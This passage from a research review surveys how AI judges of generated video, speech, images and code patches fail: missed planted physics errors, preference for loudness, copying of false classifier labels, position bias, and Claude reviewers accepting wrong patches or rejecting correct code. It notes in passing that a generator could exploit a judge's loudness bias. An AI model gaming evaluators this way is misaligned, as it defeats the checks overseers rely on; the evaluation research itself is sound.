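To test the physics checks, the researchers took 30 recordings of successful attempts with perfect physics scores. They made an unedited copy and three altered versions of each. They counted an error as detected if the altered version scored lower than the unedited copy.

| Edit | Detected | Average change in physics score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects appear doubled for 2 seconds | 55.2% | −29.8 |
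| Two neighbouring 1.5-second segments trade places | 10.3% | −2.6 |
| 1.5 seconds of video are missing | 6.9% | −2.9 |

The judge raised no false alarms on the 29 unedited copies that received a physics score, so its detections are probably real. However, it detected one of the two timing edits in only three videos and the other in only two.

The judge received 24 evenly spaced frames for its physics checks. The median successful recording lasted about 20 seconds, so the frames were roughly 0.8 seconds apart. A cut of 1.5 seconds only stretches one gap to about 2.3 seconds of action, and the resulting jump is hard to tell from normal movement.

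Sampling does not explain the missed double images as easily. In a recording of median length, a double image lasting two seconds would appear in two or three of the 24 frames. The judge detected the double image in 10 of the 13 videos where it inspected that part closely, and much less often in the others. Irawan and colleagues conclude that judges need more frames. However, the judge may have inspected that part closely because it had already detected something odd, and extra frames barely helped the judges in *Physion-Eval*.

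The judge was also too lenient on ordinary videos. Three people rated 600 of them, and the judge's physics scores averaged 24 points higher than theirs. On recordings of people, its physics scores were close to the human scores, so the gap came from generated videos. It still ranked the six generators in nearly the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. But its correlation with people on individual videos was 0.69, and a video's final score changed by about 10 points between runs.

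The benchmark also includes recordings of people failing at the tasks. These look as real as the successful attempts, so a scorer cannot tell them apart by visual quality. Irawan and colleagues' judge gave the successful attempts an average of 95.4 and the failed ones 70.1. VideoScore, an older model trained to rate general video quality, gave the successful attempts 87.5 and the failed ones 88.2.

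Other video models also make little use of frame order. In *RiskCueBench* (2026), models predicted danger from early signs in a video, and shuffling or reversing the frames lowered their performance by only 1% to 3%. This is indirect evidence, because the models were not judging generated videos and a single frame may be enough to recognise many dangers.

A scorer can learn to use the order of a video's frames. *Generative Action Tell-Tales* (2025) describes one trained on videos with shuffled, reversed and frozen frames. On new videos, its measure of abnormal motion rose as more frames were out of order. The test used the same kinds of edits as the training, so it is unclear how well the scorer would detect other errors.

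### From planted errors to natural ones

Tests with planted errors do not measure how often those errors occur naturally. Suppose a judge catches 55% of errors visible within a frame and 9% of errors between frames. It would catch 46% of all errors if 80% of a generator's errors were visible within a frame, but only 18% if 20% were. To find the actual share, people would have to check a sample of the generator's own videos for errors.

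Filtering also changes the mix of errors. In the first case, 20% of all errors are between frames. If each flawed video has one error and a developer discards every video in which the judge finds an error, errors between frames rise to about 34% of those in the remaining flawed videos. A detection rate measured before filtering would then be too high for those videos.

Planted errors can also look different from natural ones. A planted error may be a half-transparent double image, which generators do not typically produce. In one generated video, by contrast, a hammer turned into a pair of gloves while a hand was holding it. Natural errors may also be more obvious, and one video may contain several. Still, the judge gave generated videos high physics scores, which suggests that it also misses many natural errors.

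### Loudness, wording and emotion in speech

Sound gives a judge more cues that may be unrelated to quality. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) altered one feature of a speech recording at a time. Five AI judges compared the altered recording with the original for naturalness or overall quality, hearing each pair in both orders. Fifteen people compared a smaller sample. The table shows how often each group preferred the altered recording, with ties counted as half.

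| Alteration | Judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Same meaning in richer wording | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Happy instead of neutral | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 40.3% | 21.7% |

The human figures are uncertain because they come from only 12 to 18 pairs per alteration, but people do not seem to share the judges' strong preference for richer wording. Length does not explain the judges' preference, since they did not favour a recording that the researchers had lengthened with silence or repetition. The preference resembles informativeness bias in written answers, although here the richer version was not wrong.

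Human raters and AI judges both preferred louder speech, so comparing their verdicts would not reveal this preference as an error. A generator could still exploit it by raising the volume without improving the speech. The judges' explanations would not help much either, because they rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict.

### False labels for recordings

Some evaluation systems give the judge a text description of a recording that includes a label from a separate classifier. Park and colleagues tested whether six judges use such descriptions as evidence or copy the label. The descriptions contained a transcript, details about the speaker, acoustic features such as pitch, and the classifier's label for emotion or language.

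For emotion, the researchers used 240 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences in eight emotional styles. The classifier labelled 80% of them correctly. When the judges had acoustic features but no sound, they identified 13% to 19% of the emotions, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When the researchers added the classifier's label, five of the six judges reached 80%, which suggests that they were copying it.

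The researchers then supplied false labels together with the sound. The table shows how often the judges still gave the correct answer.

| Judge | Emotion, sound only | Emotion, false label and sound | Language, sound only | Language, false label and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 35% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
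| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 13% | 5% | 36% | 64% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 38% | 99% | 97% |
| Voxtral Small | 17% | 0% | 3% | 72% |

False emotion labels reduced accuracy to 10% or less for five judges. Only Audio Flamingo 3, which was best at recognising emotion from the sound, often rejected the false labels. False language labels had little effect on the four judges that could reliably recognise the language from the sound.

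Park and colleagues conclude that judges copy a label when they cannot check it by listening. That fits the emotion results, but the judges may have checked the language labels against the transcript they were also given. Five of the six identified the language at least 96% of the time from the transcript and speaker details alone, and Gemini 3 Flash rejected every false language label even without sound. Sound did help other judges, such as Audio Flamingo 3, whose accuracy with false labels rose from 80% without it to 97% with it.

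A judge that recognises 47% of emotions by listening would do better by copying a classifier that is right 80% of the time. But the judge's verdict would then add nothing to the classifier's, and the judge would be less accurate on recordings that the classifier handles badly.

The effect of a false label can depend on where it appears in the prompt. In a separate test, the researchers gave the judges the sound and a false reference label. GPT-Audio repeated a false emotion label 45% of the time when the label came after the question, and 99% when it appeared as a hint in the scoring instructions. Audio Flamingo 3 repeated 7% of false language labels placed before the question and 89% of those given as a hint. A judge that passes this test with one prompt could fail it after a small change in wording.

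### Choosing a position instead of a recording

In Park and colleagues' third test, judges compared pairs of recordings in both orders. A judge that prefers one recording should choose it in either order. Qwen3-Omni Thinking instead chose the same position both times for every pair in all four tasks, so it was right exactly half the time.

Other judges kept choosing the same position only on some tasks. Audio Flamingo 3 always did so when choosing between a clean recording and a noisy one. When it compared angry speech with neutral speech, it did so for only 10% of the pairs and was right 95% of the time. A judge that passes this test on one task may therefore still fail it on another.

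Consistent answers can also be wrong. Qwen3-Omni Instruct chose the same position in both orders for 38% of the pairs of clean and noisy recordings, and was right in 26% of comparisons. These figures imply that it preferred the noisy recording in both orders for about 55% of the pairs. Swapping the order reveals position bias, but would not reveal this error without a known correct answer.

The format of the recordings also mattered, as Manakul and colleagues had found for GPT-4o audio. Gemini 3 Flash had to decide which of two recordings came from the same speaker as a third. It was right 88% of the time when the two candidates were joined into one file, but when they were separate files, it always chose the one in the same position. Separate files reduced GPT-Audio's position bias on two other tasks, but its choices were still no more accurate than chance.

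### Same words, different tone

A judge of voice assistants needs to recognize a user's tone of voice and decide which reply suits it. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested this in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* by generating two recordings of the same words in different emotional tones and writing a suitable reply for each. A judge that attends only to the words would choose the same reply both times and be right half the time.

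In the usual setting, the judge received one recording and chose between the two replies. In an easier version, it received both recordings and matched each to its reply. When instructed to focus on emotion, Gemini 3 Pro was right 65.3% of the time with one recording and 91.0% with both. GPT-4o (53.8% and 55.9%) and the open models stayed near chance in both versions.

A judge given both recordings can compare them directly, and it needs to recognise only one to match both. A high score in this version therefore shows that the judge can detect a difference in tone, but not that it will use tone when judging a single conversation.

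Miller and colleagues then tested separately whether each judge could name the user's emotion and whether it could choose the right reply when given the emotion in writing. In 19% of the cases, Gemini 3 Pro passed both tests but still chose the wrong reply after hearing the recording. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion. Getting better at recognising emotion might help GPT-4o, but Gemini also needs to use the emotion it already recognises when choosing a reply.

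The synthetic recordings let the researchers keep the words fixed but may have made the emotions less natural. Recordings of human actors gave a similar pattern of successes and failures. In a small check, five people were right between 62% and 100% of the time, so some of these tones were hard for people to interpret too.

People were more consistent on longer conversations in which the user became frustrated partway through. The suitable reply depended on when the frustration began, because that showed which of the assistant's mistakes had caused it. Five people were right 88% to 92% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was right 79.4% of the time when it heard both versions of a conversation and was told to track the change in emotion, and 53.0% of the time when it had only one version to judge.

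## Changing the judge to bring it closer to human ratings

Researchers have tried to correct these weaknesses by rewording the question given to the judge, adding measurements of the video or audio, and training the judge on better examples. All three have brought judges closer to human ratings, but the gains were often smaller on data unlike the data used to develop the change.

### Asking about specific errors

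*PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open vision-language judges on 439 generated videos of robots handling objects. The videos came from four generators and lasted about five seconds each. A member of the research team rated the physical plausibility of each video from 1 to 4, and ratings of 3 or 4 counted as plausible. Nine of the judges received eight evenly spaced frames, and the tenth received four.

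The standard question was how physically plausible the video was. Under the revised question, the judge had to count only physics errors, such as objects that pass through each other, vanish, float, or move without being touched. It also had to ignore whether the robot succeeded and how much movement there was.

The table shows the AUC (0.5 is chance) for some of the judges on the 320 videos whose prompts matched the first frame.

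| Judge | Standard question | Physics-error question | Physics-error question plus measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The new question brought eight of the ten judges closer to human ratings. Part of the gain may come from the instruction to ignore task success and movement. One generator, MAGI, often left its robot almost still, so its videos had few visible errors but rarely showed a completed task. A judge that marks down failed tasks would score these videos too low.

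The improvement also held outside robot videos. On 926 videos from VideoPhy-2, an older benchmark that covers seven video generators, the revised question raised Qwen3-VL-32B's AUC from 0.645 to 0.720 and that of two other Qwen models by 0.04 and 0.07. All three had already improved on the robot videos, so this doesn't show whether the question would help judges from other model families.

*PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect of wording, but it is harder to interpret. The benchmark has eight yes-or-no questions per scene, such as whether a knife touches the tomato it is supposed to cut. On 100 scenes, GPT-5.4 gave the expected answer 73.9% of the time. This fell to 49.3% when the researchers replaced every question with a general one about whether the video was physically plausible.

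A fall in accuracy to about 50% is almost inevitable. Half of the expected answers are "yes" and half are "no", so a judge that always gives the same answer to the general question will be right about half the time, however well it understands the video. The expected answers also describe what should happen in the scene, so a judge that correctly reports a failure in a generated video gets a lower accuracy score.

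Correlation with human scores is a better test, and the results were mixed. GPT-5.4's scores correlated more with human scores when it was asked the specific questions (0.216) than when it was asked the general one (0.121), but Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better with the general one (0.192 against 0.165). Giving GPT-5.4 a description of the expected physics raised its correlation to 0.250, although it then gave the expected answer slightly less often.

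### Adding measurements of the video

Eight frames from a five-second video are about 0.7 seconds apart, so Milkey and colleagues also took measurements from eight frames per second, or about 40 frames. A program measured how the picture changed and tracked up to 120 points through each video. If a point disappears in the middle of the picture instead of at the edge, an object may have vanished.

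For each question, the program kept the five measurements that correlated best with human ratings on the training videos and combined them with the judge's score. With the standard question, this raised the judges' average AUC for plausibility from 0.53 to 0.61. For detecting whether a video contained any physics error, the average rose more, from 0.58 to 0.72. However, the measurements alone reached 0.70 on that task, so the judges' scores added little.

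Measurements also added little to the stronger judges once those judges were given the improved question. The full system, which averages all ten judges and adds the measurements, had an AUC of 0.72 for plausibility. Qwen3-VL-32B alone reached about 0.75 with the improved question. Picking the best of ten judges after seeing the results somewhat overstates its performance, but averaging a good judge with several weak ones can clearly be a poor choice.

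### A score that ignores the video

Milkey and colleagues compared their system with a baseline that gives every video the average human rating of its generator, without using the video itself. On the 119 videos whose prompts stated a property that the first frame did not show, such as tea as thick as molasses, the baseline had an AUC of 0.72 for plausibility and the full system had 0.71.

The baseline does well because the generators differ so much. People found 21 of MAGI's 30 videos in this group plausible, but only 5 of Wan 2.2's 30. A random plausible video is likely to come from a better generator than a random implausible one, so knowing the generator is enough to rank most such pairs correctly.

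This knowledge doesn't help choose between two videos from the same generator, where the baseline's AUC is 0.5 by construction. The full system reached 0.67 on such pairs, so it detected some differences between individual videos. This lower figure is the relevant one for selection and training.

The baseline also came close to the full system at judging whether a video followed the stated property, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.71. The judges alone averaged 0.57, even though the prompt told them the property and what should happen. Adding measurements raised this to 0.70, but some measurements may work by recognising the generator. For example, very little movement suggests a MAGI video. The researchers tested the combination on new scenes from the same four generators, so it may work less well on a fifth.

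### Checking before scoring

*FIRM-Video* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a judge check a list of requirements before it gives a score. To assess whether a video follows its prompt, a language model splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions and rates the importance of each from 1 to 5. A second model answers the questions from the video's frames. The score is the total importance of the requirements the video meets, divided by the total importance of all requirements. If three requirements are rated 5, 3 and 2, and the video misses only the last, the score is 0.8, which converts to 3 on a five-point scale.

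Checking a video's physical and visual coherence requires a different list of questions, because a prompt rarely mentions the errors a video might contain. One model first lists the objects and actions in the video without access to the prompt. A second model then writes questions about each one, such as whether an object keeps its shape. The second model is given the prompt only so that it doesn't treat intended fantasy or unusual styles as errors.

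Running several models on every video is expensive, so the researchers used the procedure to create 88,044 training examples from 29,348 videos. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on these examples to give an explanation and a score directly from eight frames, without writing a list. Human experts rated 250 other videos from 1 to 5. The table shows each judge's average distance from the experts' ratings, and the last column shows how well it ranked the videos on coherence.

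| Judge | Average error, all qualities | Average error, coherence | Spearman correlation, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.08 | 1.66 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.16 | 1.27 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.33 | 1.79 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Full checklist procedure | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| A score of 3 for every video | 1.03 | 1.14 | none |

The last row follows from the distribution of the experts' ratings. Always answering 3 would have a lower average error than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although, unlike those models, it could not rank videos. After training, the small judge ranked videos on coherence about as well as Gemini did, but its scores were much closer to the experts' scale. This helps a developer who requires a minimum score for release, but matters less for choosing the best of several videos.

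The test videos were new, but some came from the same collection as the training videos. On MJ-Bench-Video, a separate benchmark of human preferences, training also raised the judge's overall result, from 21.2 to 27.8, but the judge no longer led larger models, as Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.1. A version built on another small model, InternVL3-8B, rose from 27.2 to 31.1.

Zhang and colleagues also used the trained judge to choose the best of eight videos from each of three generators. Its choices had the highest total scores on VBench, a set of automatic measures, by 0.3 to 1.0 points out of 100. People did not compare the chosen videos. The judge could choose a different video for each measure, so the result doesn't show that it can find one video that is good overall. The researchers have not yet trained a generator on its scores.

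### Fitting the list of errors to the judge

A checklist helps little if the judge cannot recognise the errors on it, so JudgeFit, a method from *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), builds a separate list for each judge. The judge first watches 200 videos and describes in its own words the physics errors it notices. A language model groups these descriptions into about four types of error, and the judge then rates how severe each type is in every video.

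Next, a simple regression predicts human ratings from the severity scores, and the language model uses the results to edit the list of error types. It can drop a type whose scores are unrelated to human ratings, merge two types that the judge scores almost identically, redefine an unstable type, split a broad one, or add one for errors that the list doesn't cover.

An edit survives only if it raises

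correlation with people + (correlation with people − correlation using only the average severity).

The second part keeps the items on the list from all measuring the same general impression that a video looks bad. For example, suppose an edit raises the correlation from 0.30 to 0.32, but also raises the correlation for average severity alone from 0.25 to 0.32. The total falls from 0.35 (0.30 + 0.05) to 0.32 (0.32 + 0), so the method rejects the edit.

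On 100 held-out videos, the average correlation with human ratings for 16 judges rose from 0.239 with a fixed list of four areas of physics to 0.315 with the fitted lists. About half of the gain came from using each judge's own list, before any editing. Every judge improved. The best one, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, rose from 0.346 to 0.484, but GLM-4.6V rose only from 0.116 to 0.138. With 100 videos, a correlation of this size has a margin of error of nearly 0.2 either way, so many of the individual gains could be chance, though the average gain is more convincing. The held-out videos came from VideoPhy-2, like those used for fitting, so it is unclear whether the lists would work for videos from newer generators.

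A fitted list can also leave out errors that the judge cannot recognise. Only two of the 16 final lists mentioned buoyancy, and only two mentioned surface tension. Such omissions make the judge's scores less noisy, but training a generator on those scores would do little to correct the missing errors. A longer list does not necessarily bring the judge closer to human ratings either. GLM-4.6V with extended reasoning covered as many physical concepts as Gemini 3 Flash, yet its correlation with human ratings was only 0.163.

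### Training on false descriptions of images

Zou and colleagues found that some judges preferred a wrong answer to a question about an image even though they could answer the question correctly themselves. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* measures how often this happens and trains a judge, Perception-Judge, to avoid it. The training alters written answers about the images but not the images themselves.

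Each of about 3,000 training examples has three answers. The first is correct, the second has plausible reasoning but gets a visual detail wrong, such as a colour, number or position, and the third also has faulty reasoning. The judge receives a reward of 1 for ranking them in that order, 2/3 or 1/3 for a partly correct ranking, and 0 for the reverse order.

In the test, the judge had to score a correct answer above one with a false visual detail. The researchers also asked the judge about the detail directly, which let them separate perception errors from failures to use what it could see.

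| Type of error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gets the detail wrong when asked | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| Judge gets the detail right when asked, but misjudges the answers | 14.1% | 7.6% |
| All errors | 23.5% | 14.3% |

More than two thirds of the improvement came from the second type. BIRCH, which corrects the candidate answers before comparing them, targets similar failures without training.

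The test errors resembled those in the training data, so agreement with people on ordinary answers is a stricter test. On the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark, which shared no examples with the training data, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.466. Excluding ties, the share of correct choices between two answers rose only from 62.3% to 64.5%. A second judge, built on Qwen3-VL-4B, improved by similar amounts.

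Much of this gain did not depend on the false details. In a comparison that used 10,000 training examples for each method, ordinary pairs of better and worse answers raised the correlation from 0.404 to 0.454. Pairs with false details raised it to 0.458, and ranking all three answers together raised it to 0.476. The judge evaluates only written answers, so these results don't show whether similar training would help it find errors in generated images.

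### Learning when listeners hear a tie

For speech, *SpeechCritic* addresses judges' tendency to name a winner when people hear no difference. Listeners heard an English sentence and two spoken Japanese versions. They chose the better version overall, then compared the two on five qualities, where they could also call a tie. Averaged over the five qualities, most listeners called a tie in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 19.8%. So in at least 35% of all comparisons, Gemini must have named a winner where most listeners called a tie.

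A judge is miscalibrated if it gives some answers more or less often than people do. If most listeners hear no difference in 70 of 100 pairs, a judge that names a winner in 80 of the 100 reports far more differences than people hear. It may pick the extra winners by loudness or some other shortcut that consistently favours one generator.

*SpeechCritic* uses 315 comparisons labelled by people to bring Gemini's verdicts closer to human ones. It tests 14 automatic measurements, such as similarity to the original speaker's voice and difference in duration, and keeps those that best predict human verdicts. For each quality, a formula converts the gap between the two recordings' measurements into probabilities that people would prefer the first, prefer the second or call a tie. Gemini receives these probabilities as hints, together with the recordings, and may give a different verdict.

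The hints cut the average gap between Gemini's tie rate and people's from 35.2 to 24.8 percentage points on new comparisons. They also raised its F1 score on the five qualities, which penalizes both missed and wrongly given verdicts, from 42.3 to 48.5 out of 100. Accuracy on the overall winner did not clearly change, but hints about ties can't help much there because ties were not allowed.

With these hints, Gemini labelled more than 10,000 further comparisons, which the researchers used to train smaller judges based on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The table shows how often people and three judges called a tie on each quality.

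| Quality | People | Gemini | Gemini with hints | A trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's voice | 52.0% | 9.6% | 18.1% | 34.3% |
| Emotion | 25.4% | 3.1% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Timing | 39.6% | 7.4% | 12.6% | 4.6% |
| Pronunciation and accent | 70.4% | 21.5% | 46.8% | 72.9% |
| Audio artifacts | 87.9% | 57.4% | 64.7% | 87.8% |

A judge can match the human tie rate while calling ties on different pairs. A judge that called ties at random on 70% of pairs would almost match the human rate for pronunciation, but would miss 30% of the pairs that people found equal. Gemini received no hint about artifacts because no measurement predicted human verdicts on them.

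Further training can undo the correction. When the researchers used reinforcement learning with a reward that ignored ties, the judge's accuracy on the overall winner rose from 69.5% to 71.8%, but its F1 score on the five qualities fell from 52.4 to 47.6.

The method also worked for Spanish, and a judge trained only on Japanese did about as well on Spanish as one trained on Spanish (65.9% and 66.0% on the overall winner). The trained judges' advantage over Gemini did not carry over to VOX-DUB, an outside benchmark of commercial dubbing systems. Two of them had F1 scores of 38.7 and 38.8, compared with 40.0 for Gemini without hints, though coming this close is useful for much smaller models. No model tested on VOX-DUB beat a rule that always called a tie on the speaker's voice.

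### New evidence or better use of the same evidence

Of these changes, the video measurements in *PhysicsLENS* most clearly add evidence. They use about five times as many frames as the judge receives, so they can detect brief flaws that fall between the judge's frames. A program combines the measurements with the judge's score, so the judge does not have to interpret the extra frames. Access to the whole repository also adds evidence for a code reviewer that would otherwise see only the changed lines.

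The hints in *SpeechCritic* come from recordings that Gemini also receives, but they measure differences that Gemini may not detect reliably. The human labels show how large a difference must be before people care about it, which is information the recordings do not contain.

Revised questions, checklists and training on false details can help a lot, even though they don't show the judge any more of the video or image. Many errors come from evidence that the judge can perceive but does not use. A developer can check for such errors by asking the judge directly about a flaw it missed. If it answers correctly, a better question or further training may be enough. Otherwise, the judge probably needs more frames or a separate measurement, and some flaws may require a different judge.

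## Experiments on model review of code changes

A judge of code can run what it is judging, which gives it evidence that judges of images and speech lack. Tests catch many faults, so a model reviewer is most useful for the faults that tests miss. Reviewers are only moderately reliable at catching these. In a November 2026 experiment, the best reviewers rejected slightly more than half of the faulty patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Results on good code vary much more. Reviewers rejected about 6% of it in some experiments and more than 80% in others.

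### What tests leave out

A test checks code only on particular inputs, so a function that sorts names could pass every test and still crash on an empty list if none of the tests includes one. The SWE-ABS project wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Shen and colleagues report that these tests reject 18.6% of 14,446 patches that had passed the original ones.

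The people who maintain a piece of software may reject a patch even if it works. In METR's study *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told whether a person or a model had written them. Most of the pull requests had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that maintainers would refuse to merge about half of the patches that pass, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

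That inconsistency is large. When the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, they accepted only 68% of them. Even an excellent judge would therefore often disagree with a single maintainer. The maintainers rejected some patches for code quality problems, such as verbose code, and a judge that looks only for functional defects would pass those patches. The newest generator in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share may differ for current models.

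### CriticGPT and people working with it

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, June 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write comments on faults in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. To ensure the bugs were hard to find, they checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

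CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. Those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they did not know some of the libraries. Reviewers with more expertise could probably have beaten the model.

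The advantage is less clear for bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own. The paper's abstract says model critiques were preferred over human ones in 63% of cases, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the same figure for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's.

The critic also invented problems and complained about trivial ones more often than people did. In another test, contractors started with the critic's comments and edited them. The resulting reviews were about as comprehensive as the critic's and more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented problems than the critic's reviews but more than unassisted human ones. According to OpenAI, other contractors preferred these joint reviews to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time. The contractors often deleted the critic's comments but seldom added their own, so they mostly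 filtered out false alarms.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a much lower rating to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

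The code in these tests was short and came without a repository, so the results are weak evidence of how well models review the larger changes that tools such as OpenAI's later reviewer handle in daily use.

### Claude 5.5 models on patches that pass the tests

Shen and colleagues tested much newer reviewers on harder cases in November 2026. They used 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but by the corrected labels only 35 were correct and 55 were wrong. Of the wrong patches, 52 failed a stronger SWE-ABS test. For each of the other three, the researchers found an input that the official fix handles and the patch does not.

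Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at three effort levels. The effort setting controls how much a model thinks, writes and uses tools before it answers. The researchers publicly registered their plan for Opus in advance, but the tests of the two smaller models were exploratory.

Two of the three authors have a stake in automated review. Zax Shen paid for the experiments and develops Trust My Bot, a system for running coding agents. Hanling Zhang is a member of Trust My Bot. The paper does not say whether they charge for the system. Zixu Wang declares no competing interests. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, computed the statistics and drafted the paper, and the authors reviewed its work.

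| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
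| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low. The difference is statistically clear for Opus and Haiku, but not quite for Sonnet. Opus barely improved beyond medium effort, while the smaller models kept improving. At high effort, Haiku cost about a fifteenth as much as Opus and accepted only three more wrong patches and rejected two more correct ones.

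The model accepted all the patches it reviewed without thinking. These included 12 of the 33 correct patches that Opus accepted at low effort and 6 of the 37 wrong ones. The low false-alarm rate at this setting therefore comes partly from accepting patches by default.

Across all settings, 290 reviews accepted a wrong patch, and 111 of them described the defect that made it wrong. This count is uncertain because Claude models classified the reviews and no person checked the results. The reviewer may have decided that the defect lay outside the request. Khan and colleagues found similar cases among models judging images, which mentioned an error without lowering the score.

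Opus had also memorized many of the official fixes in training. For 38 of 67 issues, it reproduced every changed line that was not already in the issue text when given only that text. This did not seem to help it review patches. At high effort, it accepted 57% of wrong patches when it had memorized the whole fix and 31% when it had memorized only part. The fully memorized issues may be harder to review, but Opus may also have accepted patches because they resembled the memorized fix. Its error rates on new, private code could be quite different.

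### How many of the wrong patches are really wrong?

The labels are the weakest part of the study because SWE-ABS derives its tests from the official fixes, so a test may check something that the issue never mentioned. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that the issue required the behaviour checked by the failing test for 6 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, that it did not for 32, and that 14 were unclear. The remaining three had no failing test. Without those 32 patches, the effect of effort is no longer statistically clear for any of the three models.

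Leaving out the 32 patches with doubtful labels also changes the estimated error rates. Opus at high effort accepted 25 of all 55 patches labelled wrong (45%), but only 8 of the 23 that remain without those 32 (35%). It rejected 15 of the 32, so if all of them were in fact acceptable, its false alarms would rise from 2 of 35 correct patches (6%) to 17 of 67 (25%). Correcting the labels could therefore lower one error rate and raise the other. People would have to recheck the 32 patches to find out which rates are closer to the truth.

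### What a review gate would let through

The study's error rates show what a gate would do in practice. Suppose that agents submit 1,000 patches that pass the existing tests, and that 16.7% of them are wrong, which is the share that SWE-ABS rejects for Django. With Opus at high effort as the reviewer, the expected results are:

| | Wrong patches | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 167 | 833 |
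| Accepted | 76 | 785 |
| Rejected | 91 | 48 |

Correct patches would make up 91.2% of those accepted, compared with 83.3% without a reviewer. The reviewer rejects only 6% of correct patches, but about a third of its rejections would be false alarms because there are five times as many correct patches as wrong ones. The 1,000 reviews would cost about $120. Haiku at high effort would cost about $8, let 85 wrong patches through, and reject 95 correct ones.

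These figures are rough because the study had only 35 correct patches. Two false alarms among 35 patches give a 95% interval of about 2% to 19% for the false-alarm rate, so the number of correct patches rejected could be anywhere from 13 to 155.

The verdicts in this example would also save little human work for a team that only wants to measure how often its agents succeed. Under Dorner and colleagues' formula, they could replace at most about 28% of the human labels.

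### Rejecting correct code

Other experiments found the opposite pattern, with few false acceptances and many false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, March 2026) tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. The models saw the task description and one solution, and could not run the code. Some prompts asked only whether the code met the requirement. Others also asked for an explanation and a corrected version if the answer was no. The table shows results on one of the benchmarks, HumanEval.

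| Judge | Correct code rejected, yes or no only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted, yes or no only | Buggy code accepted, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
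| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

The longer prompt made every judge stricter but worse overall by Youden's J, because false alarms rose more than detections. GPT-4o's J fell from 71% to 27%. On MBPP, another benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 87.9% of correct solutions with the longer prompt. Asking for a fix may encourage a judge to find faults in correct code.

When judges wrongly rejected code, they claimed a general error in the logic in 48% of their explanations, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, they added a requirement that was not in the task. They rarely complained about style or speed, so telling them to ignore style would not solve the problem.

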